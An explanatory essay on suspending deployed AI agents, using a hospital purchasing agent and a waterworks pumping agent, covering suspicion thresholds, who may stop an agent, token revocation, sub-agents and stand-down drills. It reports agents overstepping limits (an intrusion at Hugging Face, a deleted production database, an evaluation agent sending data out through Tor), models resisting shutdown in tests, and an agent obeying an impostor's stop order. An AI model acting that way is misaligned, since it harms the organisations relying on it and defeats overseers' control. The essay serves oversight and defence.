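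Outsiders sometimes notice an agent's misbehavior before its operator does. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. For the hospital, the outsider may be a supplier's clerk who phones to ask why a payment has not arrived. An attacker could make the same call, so staff should call back on a number already on file before they believe the caller. They can hold payments to that supplier in the meantime, which does almost no harm.

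### Reversibility, speed and dependence

How much suspicion justifies stopping an agent depends on its task. If people can undo the agent's mistakes, the hospital can wait for better evidence. A buyer can cancel a mistaken glove order until the supplier ships it, but money sent to a forger's account is often gone. Weaker evidence is enough when the agent can do damage quickly, because more harm occurs while people are still working out what is happening. A water tower takes hours to drain, but an agent can approve a hundred invoices in a minute. Stronger evidence is needed when services depend heavily on the agent, because stopping it does more harm.

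The hospital should therefore set separate thresholds for suspending payments and orders. Slight suspicion is enough to hold payments, which are fast, hard to reverse and rarely urgent. Stopping catheter orders requires stronger evidence, or a buyer who is ready to take over. The waterworks can also suspend its agent on slight suspicion, because its local controller can take over.

### A worked decision rule

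Suppose the hospital suspects that an attacker has compromised its agent, and let *p* be the probability that it is right. If it is right and the agent keeps running, the hospital loses €2 million. Suspending the agent costs €40,000, mainly for buyers' overtime and delayed orders, and prevents the whole loss. Restricting the agent, by having staff release every payment, costs €5,000 and prevents 90% of the loss, leaving €200,000 at risk. The hospital pays for either measure even if the suspicion is wrong.

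| Option | Expected cost (€) | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2,000,000*p* | 2,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Restrict | 5,000 + 200,000*p* | 5,200 | 25,000 | 65,000 |
| Suspend | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Restricting is cheaper than continuing when

5,000 + 200,000*p* < 2,000,000*p*

5,000 < 1,800,000*p*

*p* > 0.28%, or about 1 in 360.

Suspending is cheaper than restricting when

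40,000 < 5,000 + 200,000*p*

35,000 < 200,000*p*

*p* > 17.5%, or a little more than 1 in 6.

The hospital should restrict the agent on very slight suspicion of compromise, and suspend it well before compromise becomes more likely than not. If the hospital can't restrict the agent, suspending it is better than letting it continue once the probability of compromise exceeds 2%.

In general, let *L* be the loss, *p* its probability, *r* the cost of restriction, *s* the cost of suspension and *e* the share of the loss that restriction prevents. Restriction is better than taking no action when *p* exceeds *r*/(*eL*), and suspension is better than restriction when *p* exceeds (*s* − *r*)/((1 − *e*)*L*).

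The second threshold is very sensitive to *e*. If restriction prevents only half the loss, perhaps because the attacker is after the orders rather than the payments, suspension is better than restriction once the probability reaches 3.5%. If restriction prevents 99%, the formula gives a threshold of 175%, which is above any possible probability, so suspension is never better than restriction. A manager who doesn't yet know what is wrong can't be sure that a restriction covers it, which is a reason to suspend earlier than the basic figures suggest.

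The threshold also depends on the fallback. If the hospital has too few trained buyers and a suspension costs €100,000, the threshold rises from 17.5% to 47.5%. Above €205,000, restricting the agent is better than suspending it, even if the hospital is certain that the agent is compromised. A deployer that neglects its fallback thus makes it rational to leave a suspect agent with some of its authority.

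The rule so far treats the choice as final, but a hospital can restrict the agent first and then investigate. Suppose the loss would build up evenly over ten hours, and the hospital needs one hour to find out whether the agent is compromised. Suppose a suspension also costs the full €40,000 even if it ends early, because the hospital has already called in its buyers. If the agent is compromised, the hospital loses €20,000 during that hour, a tenth of the €200,000 still at risk, and then pays €40,000 to suspend. The expected cost of this plan is 5,000 + 60,000*p*, which is less than the cost of immediate suspension if *p* is below 58%. If the whole loss would fall in the first hour, the investigation comes too late, and the threshold returns to 17.5%.

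### Where the rule runs out

No one has published figures on how often attackers compromise purchasing agents, so a manager has to guess *p* and may be far off. A rough guess is often good enough because the rule's two thresholds are far apart. A manager who can't say whether the probability is 2% or 12% should restrict the agent in either case.

An invented example shows how to estimate the probability that an alarm is real. Suppose the agent is compromised on 100 of 100,000 working days. The hospital's alarm goes off on 90 of those 100 days and on 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998 days. Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are real, or 4.3%, so an alarm alone justifies restricting the agent but not suspending it. A buyer then calls the supplier, who denies having changed its bank details. If suppliers deny the change in half of the real cases and in 1% of the false alarms, 45 real cases and about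 20 false alarms remain. The probability that the agent is compromised is now 69%, and the hospital should suspend it.

False alarms also wear people down, which the rule doesn't account for because it treats each alarm as the first. With 250 working days a year, this alarm produces about five false alarms a year and a real one roughly every four and a half years. Responding to the false alarms would cost €200,000 a year if the deployer suspended the agent each time, and €25,000 if it restricted the agent instead. After 20 false alarms, staff may also stop taking them seriously. Perez recounts how, in 2014, operators at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed high-pressure alarms to a long-standing problem with condensate. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. A deployer should record how many of its alarms are real and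 rework any trigger that almost always produces false ones.

Danger to life can't be measured in money, and it can exist whether the agent stops or continues. One workable approach is to rule out any option that would take the service below its minimum, then apply the calculation only to the rest. Suppose that at the waterworks the local controller is out of order, the nearest operator is two hours away, and the tower holds enough water for ninety minutes. Suspending the agent with the pumps off would empty the tower before the operator arrived. But the utility could switch the pumps on and block any command from the agent to switch them off. The tower might then overflow, but that is a much smaller problem than leaving the town without water.

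When every option endangers someone, the manager has to compare how many people each one puts at risk and how likely the harm is. The manager should also look for a way to suspend only part of the agent's authority. A hospital, for example, might let the agent order only ten critical items and have a pharmacist or nurse confirm each order by telephone.

### Limits that act without a human

In 2026, a coding agent reportedly deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. No manager could have read an alert and reached a decision in that time. Procurement payments can be just as fast, since an instant euro transfer must reach the recipient within ten seconds. When harm is this quick and hard to undo, only a limit already in place can prevent it.

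The simplest limit is to block an action entirely. The database rejects every deletion the agent attempts, and the bank rejects every payment to an account that isn't on the hospital's list. Where the agent sometimes needs to take these actions, Perez proposes delaying their irreversible effects. The bank holds a transfer before it settles, or the system keeps deleted data recoverable. A one-day hold on payments to new bank accounts would give the hospital a day to notice a forgery instead of ten seconds. He would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, and make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous, as with an urgent catheter order.

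Automatic suspension goes further, because software decides to remove all of the agent's authority. OpenAI says it ultimately wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". After the Hugging Face break-in, it set up an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. According to Axios, the staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company told two members of the US Congress in September that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, but did not give them the logs from the July incident. There is no public evidence yet of how well such a system works.

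The 30-minute rule sensibly requires the agent to stop if nobody can settle the doubt. But it is far too slow for a case like PocketOS, because 30 minutes is long enough for 200 deletions like the one there.

The main argument for automatic suspension is that people hesitate, as the pilots do. Perez notes that certified flight-control systems already override the crew in some situations. But an automatic stop turns every false alarm into a full suspension, with nobody to check whether the timing is bad. Attackers can also target the stop mechanism. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant built to reprogram the safety controllers, the equipment meant to shut the plant down safely. An attacker who learns what triggers the hospital's automatic suspension might not even need malware, because one crafted email could take the agent out of service on the busiest day of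 the year.

The right choice therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Software can safely block individual actions, hold payments and impose restrictions, since people can reverse all of these within minutes. It can also suspend an agent if the fallback starts automatically, as the pump controller does. The hospital's ordering falls back on people, so the duty manager should decide whether to suspend that agent. If she hasn't decided within 30 minutes, the agent is suspended by default. This does little harm at night, because even the scarcest items can wait a day.

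These arrangements are a matter of judgement rather than established practice. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They add that the practices and evidence behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

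### Who may restrict and who may suspend

The person who notices a problem often lacks the authority to stop the machine. Oil refineries have faced this for decades. US federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators, while other workers may only refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. California changed this for refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. As Perez describes the rule, employers must guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown "based on a process safety hazard". The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

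Splitting the power in this way suits agents as well. A storeroom assistant may be the first to see that the glove shelf is empty, but she can't judge what a suspension would do to the operating theatres. Restriction is cheap enough to hand to more people than suspension. The hospital's rules might look like this:

| Who | What they may do alone |
|---|---|
| Any employee | Recommend a suspension, and receive an answer within 15 minutes |
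| Any trained buyer | Restrict the agent by holding payments or blocking orders to one supplier |
| The duty manager | Suspend the agent |
| The night site manager | Suspend the agent if the duty manager doesn't answer within ten minutes |
| The finance director and the head of the agent project | Request a review, but not cancel a suspension |

The promise of an answer matters because people who raise an alarm and hear nothing start to act on their own. In 2013, a carriage on the London Underground filled with smoke at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked as designed, but because nobody told them that and the doors stayed shut, about thirteen people climbed out onto the track. Similarly, a buyer who gets no reply might change the agent's password without telling whoever is tracing its orders.

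The last row covers whether a decision to suspend can be overruled, which organisation charts often leave unclear. Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* that a table of roles can record who is responsible for a decision without settling whether one person may overrule another. They are writing about who accepts the risk of a software change, but a suspension raises the same problem. The head of the agent project has a reason to keep it running, and if he can cancel the duty manager's decision, she doesn't hold the power to suspend.

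A small hospital may not be able to afford a duty manager on call at night who understands the agent. It can instead limit what the agent may do unsupervised. If the agent only prepares payments overnight and a buyer releases them in the morning, little can happen during the night that needs an immediate decision. The waterworks can't do this because the town uses water at night too, but its shift operator can suspend the agent without asking anyone because the controller takes over.

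Anyone authorized to suspend the agent also has to be able to do it. The duty manager needs a working login, instructions she has used before, and an up-to-date list of the agent's accounts. The annual exercise should therefore begin with her making the decision and carrying it out without help from the IT department.

Giving many people the power to stop something leads to misuse. A British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. For years, Washington's transit authority didn't publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. After the escalator death near Boston, the transit authority there ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, Perez reports, someone used the stop within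 about two minutes. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the view that people use a stop more readily when they have been told they may.

Pranks are a minor concern because hospital staff are easier to identify than train passengers. Fear of blame is a bigger concern, since a manager who suspends the agent needlessly causes a visible cost of €40,000, while waiting usually has no visible consequences. The rules should state that a suspension based on an agreed trigger is correct even if the alarm proves false.

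### Checking who gave the order

A stop order can itself be an attack. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, describes a stranger on a messaging platform who changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. It had inferred who its owner was "primarily from the display name and conversational tone", according to the passage that Perez quotes.

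Researchers worry a good deal about agents that refuse to stop, but this agent stopped too readily. If it had worked for the hospital, the stranger would have halted purchasing and destroyed the records. Worst of all, he would have gained control of its accounts and could have placed orders and approved payments himself.

Perez concludes that neither verifying who gave a stop order nor carrying it out should depend on the agent. In practice, the duty manager gives the order to the staff who control the accounts, or to a separate program, instead of to the agent. They verify her identity with a second login factor or by calling her back on a known number. The hospital should also limit stop orders to removing authority, so that no order can transfer that authority to someone else or delete records. An impostor who gets through can then cause nothing worse than a needless suspension.

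Verification takes time, and a compromised agent may be doing damage meanwhile, so the check should be proportionate to the step. A trained buyer who is already logged in can hold payments with one click. A complete suspension can wait two minutes for a callback, because the agent's most dangerous power, making payments, is already blocked.

### The deployer's duty under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two provisions on stopping an AI system that is in use, both of which apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use of the system, and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may present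 a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

This duty is stricter than the decision rule above. "Reason to consider" is a low standard of evidence, and the article does not mention the harm a suspension might cause or whether a restriction would be enough. Read literally, it would require a utility to suspend a high-risk pumping agent on reasonable suspicion even if the utility's controller were broken and its water tower nearly empty. A court would probably apply the article with common sense, but the article gives a manager no guidance on what to do in that situation.

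Perez also points out that neither article specifies who may order a halt, what evidence is sufficient, or when the system may resume. The deployer monitors the system against the provider's instructions and gets no independent means of finding risks that they overlook. The wording concerns risks from using the system as instructed, and it isn't obvious that this includes an agent under an attacker's control. The Act does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could meet that requirement with a table like the one above.

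It is unclear whether the Act covers either agent. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in water supply. An agent that shifts pumping to cheap hours may not be a safety component, although it is more likely to count as one if its failure could drain the tower. Hospital purchasing isn't on the list.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, a deployer's own rules and contracts largely determine when it must suspend an agent.

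### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez has tried to measure how often AI systems are stopped. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400. For each incident, they read a summary and up to eight reports and judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, which left 1,213.

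In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by private organisations such as the developer, 58 were orders by government bodies and 41 were court orders. Platforms or cloud companies cut off the system in 34 cases, and an automatic technical cut-off, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, someone had a means of stopping it but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but either the authority to order it or the technology to carry it out was missing.

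| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

Missing authority is the most common problem overall, but it matters less for a deployer than the total suggests. Perez mostly uses "authority" to mean a legal power to make someone else stop, as with a risk-scoring tool that courts kept using despite documented problems. A hospital already has the power to suspend its own agent. Its situation is closer to the agentic cases, which usually lacked the technology for a stop, and to the 340 incidents in which a stop was available but not used. The count of 340 is uncertain, because when the two models gave different answers about whether a stop had been available, Perez's rules placed many of the disputed incidents in this group.

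The 80% figure is not the chance that a harmful system will go unstopped, because the database depends on public reports. An organisation that quietly suspends a faulty agent before it does damage has nothing to report. The database also defines a stop strictly. After a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident counts as "no stop" because the harm was already complete.

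The coding is unreliable in places. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on what could have stopped it in only 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, he changed the coding of five. He had deliberately picked hard cases, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower, but both models can evidently make the same mistake. The split between authority and technology also depends on a rule Perez set in advance, which counts deepfakes and similar content on platforms as lacking authority. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases.

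The biggest weakness of this evidence for purchasing or pumping agents is that it includes few comparable cases. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved agentic systems, a category that includes self-driving cars and robots. Of the 30 agentic cases in which the technology to stop was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots, and six software agents.

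## Carrying out the suspension

An agent may be halfway through tasks in several systems when the order to suspend it arrives. If staff remove its access in the wrong sequence, they may leave it able to act, or leave a delivery or a pump in a worse state than before.

### Immediate and controlled stops

Engineers distinguish between cutting a machine's power and stopping it in a controlled way. Under IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, a category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately, and the machine coasts to rest. In a category 1 stop, the machine brakes under power, and the power goes off once it has stopped. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, whichever is safer. A heavy saw blade can spin for a long time after its motor loses power, so it may be better to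 brake it before cutting the power.

Perez uses process plants as his example of systems that have to be shut down in sequence. Suppose a refinery furnace heats oil flowing through steel tubes. Operators would cut the fuel first and keep the oil moving while the furnace cools, because a hot tube can overheat and burst if the oil in it stops flowing. Cutting all the power at once would stop the oil pump along with the burners.

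The equivalent of a category 0 stop for an agent is to disable all its access at once. This is the right choice when an attacker may be in control, but it can interrupt a task halfway. Suppose the hospital's agent is moving a catheter order to a faster supplier. It cancels the old order and would place the new one twenty seconds later. If the hospital disables the agent in between, no catheters are on order, and the hospital has only two days' supply left.

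In a controlled stop, the hospital blocks new tasks, gives those in progress a minute to finish, and then disables the agent's access. The program that carries out the agent's requests, not the agent itself, has to enforce the time limit. An agent that performs 30 actions a minute can still perform 30 more in that time. That is acceptable if it has been ordering the wrong glove size, but not if it is paying a forger. The hospital can also stop payments immediately and orders in a controlled way. A category 2 stop corresponds to pausing the agent while its keys still work. That isn't a suspension, because the agent regains all its authority as soon as anyone resumes it.

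The choice is easier when the agent's tools combine several steps into one request. The purchasing system could offer a single "replace order" function that cancels the old order only after the new supplier has accepted, so an interruption can't leave the hospital without an order. At the waterworks, the agent could request "stop pump 2" and let the local controller slow the pump and close its valve in the right sequence. If the agent commanded the valve and the pump separately, it might lose access just after closing the valve, and the pump would run against the closed valve until it overheated.

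### From holding payments to isolating the network

The hospital has several options short of a full suspension, and one that goes further.

| Measure | What the agent can no longer do | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Hold payments | Release money | Orders, emails to suppliers, changes to records |
| Read-only access | Order, send or change anything | Reading contracts and stock records, scheduled jobs, sub-agents with their own access |
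| Full suspension | Use any account, key or delegated task | The software and the model, payments and orders already sent |
| Network isolation | Reach any other system, including the model | Software on the isolated machine, payments and orders already sent, copies of keys elsewhere that nobody has revoked |

An attacker who controls an agent with read-only access can still read contract prices and may be able to send them out, because even a request to open a web page can carry data in the address. Network isolation blocks such requests, but it may also cut off people. If the pumping agent shares a server with the operators' display, isolating the server leaves the operators unable to see the water level in the tower.

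An organisation that only tests agents can go straight to the last two rows. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a public software project in one run. The institute then stopped all related evaluations, not just that run, and disabled internal access. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that the institute isolated the machines within an hour. No essential service depended on those evaluations, so stopping too many of them did little harm.

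The 2026 Singapore Consensus also recommends graded measures. Bengio and colleagues define interruptibility as operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. They ask developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning and provide steps between slowing an agent and ending it. Deployers decide how serious a problem must be to justify each step. Whoever controls the systems the agent runs on must also reverse its effects where necessary. For the purchasing agent, that could be the hospital, a cloud company or both, so their contract should specify who is responsible.

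One method they describe is IBM's "containment ladder", which first limits how often an agent may use its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and finally uses a "non-recoverable kill switch". The first two steps would suit the hospital, but the last would not, because the hospital should be able to restore the agent after a suspension. They also describe Google Cloud's idea of bundling an agent's actions so that people can undo each bundle as a unit. This could work well for changes to the hospital's own records, but it won't recover money that has reached another bank or water that has drained from a tower.

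Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so no part of a suspension should depend on the agent's cooperation. The Singapore report states this firmly but gives little procedural detail. It leaves to future research how to retire agents safely, including how to revoke their credentials and end their sub-agents and background tasks. Suspending an agent requires much the same work, so for now each deployer has to write its own procedure.

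### The NCSC's advice on pulling the plug

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies behind the May guidance, has since published advice on emergency controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August 2026 and reports that it followed several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

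Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately at any time. The NCSC warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that organisations should also be able to quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its connection to the infrastructure that runs the model.

Cutting the connection to the model is a useful second safeguard because it stops the agent from deciding to use any key the hospital has overlooked. But the software around the model may still carry out requests it has already received. Some agent software switches to a second model when the first stops responding, so staff have to block that connection as well.

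The NCSC's advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents, where an immediate halt is usually safe. A utility can follow the same advice only if something else takes control of its pumps at the moment the agent loses it.

### Blocking new actions

Suppose the hospital's duty manager orders a full suspension at 10:00. Staff should first block new actions at the gateway, a program that passes every request from the agent to other systems. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends such a gateway for spotting unusual behaviour, like a sudden jump in requests. The gateway can also refuse every request through a single rule, which takes effect within seconds, before anyone has worked out which accounts the agent holds. Staff can remove the rule just as quickly.

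The block fails if the agent can go around it, for example by logging in to a supplier's portal directly. Turner reports that the NCSC also suggests a remedy for this, in which a proxy, an intermediary much like the gateway, adds credentials to the agent's requests without showing them to the agent. The agent then can't use the credentials elsewhere or pass them on. Older supplier portals may not work with a proxy, so most deployers will still have some credentials to revoke.

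### Why a disabled account may keep working

When an agent logs in, an identity service usually issues it a token, a digital pass with an expiry time. The agent presents the token with each request. Many systems check only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, without contacting the identity service to confirm that the account is still active. Disabling the account stops the agent from getting another token, but these systems will accept the one it already has until it expires.

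Okta, which sells identity services, offers a "kill switch" for AI agents. To use it, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but existing ones remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. The switch has no automatic trigger yet, although Okta plans to add one. A hospital that relies on it would need its own alerts and written instructions for whoever is on duty.

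The most actions a suspended agent can still take is its speed multiplied by its token's remaining life. At 30 actions a minute, an agent that obtained its token just before the suspension could take up to 1,800 more actions if the token lasts 60 minutes, or 150 if it lasts five. If the suspension comes at a random moment in the token's life, the averages are 900 and 75. The hospital's agent normally places 400 orders a day, so 1,800 actions could amount to more than four days of orders.

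The NCSC therefore recommends the shortest viable lifetime for credentials, which depends on the task. With five-minute tokens, an agent has to renew its access 288 times a day, and if the identity service goes down for ten minutes, the agent stops too. That is acceptable for payments, which can wait. An hour may be fine for reading stock levels, where a misused token does less damage. Even with short lifetimes, a block at the gateway is still needed, because an agent can perform four or five actions in nine seconds, the time it took to delete PocketOS's database.

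Staff should also disable the agent's account before cancelling its token, because the agent can request a new token while the account still works. Some systems never check with the identity service, so revocation has no effect on them, and the hospital has to block the agent's account in the receiving system. A technician in a hurry might instead replace the key that the identity service uses to sign all tokens. That would stop the agent, but it could also log out the six buyers who are about to take over its work.

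API keys (long passwords that programs use) often have no expiry date, and changing the password on a supplier's portal may not end a session that is already open. The hospital needs to know in advance how to end the agent's access to each account.

The decision to suspend an agent adds to the delay caused by its token. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from industries such as aviation to coding agents inside a hypothetical AI company. It finds that slow monitoring or intervention can make an otherwise sound control ineffective. If the hospital's manager takes the full 30 minutes to decide, an unrestricted agent can perform 900 actions before the decision. The total can reach 2,700 if its token then lasts another 60 minutes, or 1,050 if the token lasts five. Since 900 of those 1,050 actions come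 before the decision, shortening the token further would achieve little.

### Sub-agents, queues and scheduled jobs

The purchasing agent may have started a second agent, with its own mailbox and token, to chase late deliveries. Disabling the first agent doesn't necessarily affect the second. In a hypothetical military example from Eurasia Review, an operator withdraws an agent's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the withdrawal, but a delegated agent keeps changing shipments through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

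To find sub-agents, staff should check the identity service's list of everything that holds a token and the gateway's record of what is sending requests, because the agent's own account of what it has started may be incomplete. The search is much easier if the hospital has set a rule that delegated access ends when the delegating agent's access ends. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, similarly recommends that every delegated task inherit the original agent's limits, including when its credential expires.

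Sometimes an agent places orders under a buyer's own account. Disabling that account would also lock out the buyer, whom the hospital now needs. Sherlock, in IT Brew, recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. If the hospital hasn't done this, it should withdraw the permission the buyer gave the agent and leave her account active.

Staff should next freeze any orders that the agent has approved but the purchasing system has not yet sent. For example, the system may hold 60 orders that the agent approved before 10:00 and that will go out at 11:00. Staff should freeze these rather than delete them, because most are probably legitimate and all may be evidence. A buyer can then release the essential ones after a quick check. Standing orders for critical items should continue unless there is reason to think the agent has changed them.

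Scheduled jobs are easy to miss because they show no activity until they run. One may reorder stock every night at 2:00, and another may restart the agent each morning. Many data centres also run software that automatically restarts any program that stops. An agent that a technician shuts down may be running again a minute later, and it can resume its work if staff have left any of its credentials active. Staff should also save the agent's memory and logs before shutting it down, because a restart may erase them.

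### Payments and orders already sent

Gulf News points out that if an agent has already sent a payment, the business has to find out whether it is complete, pending or can still be stopped. For the hospital, this is the most urgent of the later steps, because the payments its agent approved at 9:40 leave the bank at noon. One person should call the bank while another is still disabling accounts.

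Under EU payment law, a customer can withdraw a future-dated payment until the end of the business day before it is due. After that, or if the payment is due the same day, the bank has to agree. Once the money has left, the hospital's bank can usually only ask the receiving bank to return it. The hospital should therefore arrange in advance for a named contact at the bank who can hold a batch of payments, and agree how that contact will verify the caller. The hospital can then decide during the review which invoices to pay.

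Suppliers need more selective instructions, because if the hospital asked all of them to hold everything, it would stop its own deliveries of catheters. A buyer can go through the agent's recent orders and ask suppliers to ship essential items in normal quantities and hold the rest. If the agent ordered four thousand boxes of gloves, the supplier could send forty now, but the rest should wait even if gloves are essential. The buyer should call first about the orders that will ship soonest, then about the largest.

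Staff should record every call in a shared list, noting the order or payment, its status and who confirmed it. A buyer who takes over at noon can then see that the supplier has already shipped the catheters, and avoid ordering them again.

### Equipment, and proof that the activity has ceased

At the waterworks, the operator first puts the equipment in its safe state by switching the pumps to the local controller. The operator then checks that the pumps respond and that the tower's level is moving as expected before disabling the agent. If an attacker is sending dangerous commands, the operator has to block the agent immediately, without waiting for these checks. The controller then takes over automatically, but the operator should still check the valves, because the controller may not detect that the agent left one half open. Cutting the power to a large pump at full speed can send a pressure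 wave through the main and burst it, so if the pumps have to stop, they need a controlled shutdown.

The last step is to confirm from outside the agent that its activity has stopped. Gulf News warns that a dashboard can show no activity while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The hospital should therefore ask the bank for its list of recent instructions, ask the main suppliers for their latest orders, and check the gateway and the identity service for requests that got through. A technician can also try each of the agent's old tokens and keys on a harmless request, which should fail every time.

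The hospital can't rely on a short period without activity from the agent. If the longest-lived token lasts an hour, a quiet half hour is weak evidence that the agent has stopped, and a job that runs every Monday won't run again until Monday. Waiting a week is impractical, so staff have to check the schedules and confirm that each job is off. They should also keep an alert for any further use of the agent's credentials.

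### Knight Capital's remedy

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, tried to repair a faulty trading system without disconnecting it from the market. They made the problem worse, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The system was a router, not an AI agent. It split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had prepared new code for its eight servers, but a technician forgot to install it on one of them. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The function also no longer stopped when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the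 function. When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to exchanges after the customers' orders had been filled.

Staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old function, and without the new code, incoming orders activated it there too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. The order does not estimate how much of the loss resulted from the attempted fix.

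Undoing the most recent change or restoring an earlier version of an agent is a repair, and it may fail if staff have misunderstood the fault. At Knight, disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades whatever code was on the servers. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk also lagged under the volume of trades and produced inaccurate reports, so staff were diagnosing the fault with bad information.

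Disconnecting the router, which generally handled 1% or more of trading in listed US shares, would have forced customers to wait or use another broker. A hospital that disconnects its agent from suppliers faces similar disruption, but has prepared for it. Staff can then look for the fault without new orders going out every second.

### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has ceased all activity and can no longer access any systems. The article argues that no agent should get access to a system until it passes the drill, and that organisations must run the drill with agents working together. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that testing agents one at a time can miss what they do as a group.

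Tsipursky proposes a suspension drill for broadband companies. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending supplier notice and a queued account update. Halfway through, the company withdraws the agent's permission. It then checks independently, rather than relying on a dashboard's status light, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded all of this.

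The hospital could run the drill in a test copy of its purchasing system, with a simulated bank and simulated suppliers. The drill would include the purchasing agent, the agent that follows up on deliveries and a third that matches invoices to orders. Testers would plant 20 unfinished actions without telling the staff how many there are. The pass marks below are examples.

| What to measure | Where the evidence comes from | Pass mark |
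|---|---|---|
| Time from the order to the last new action by any agent | Simulated bank and suppliers | Two minutes |
| Old credentials that still work | A technician's attempts to use them | None |
| Queued or scheduled jobs that run anyway | Simulated bank and suppliers, over a full day | None |
| Planted unfinished actions that staff find | The testers' list | All 20 |
| Essential orders that buyers can place by hand | Simulated suppliers | 120 a day |

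Suppose the purchasing agent stops after 40 seconds, but the delivery-chasing agent has its own key, which nobody has revoked, and sends suppliers another 60 emails over the next 15 minutes. The purchasing agent would pass a test on its own, but the group fails because suppliers are still receiving instructions that the hospital believes it has stopped. A group can also fail if the software that coordinates the agents detects that one has stopped and gives its tasks to another.

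The last row of the table matters as much as the others, because a hospital that stops its agents in 40 seconds but then runs out of catheters has not passed. The standard that Eurasia Review proposes for defence systems also requires that people be able to revoke authority across all delegated processes, confirm this from independent records, and continue essential functions without the AI.

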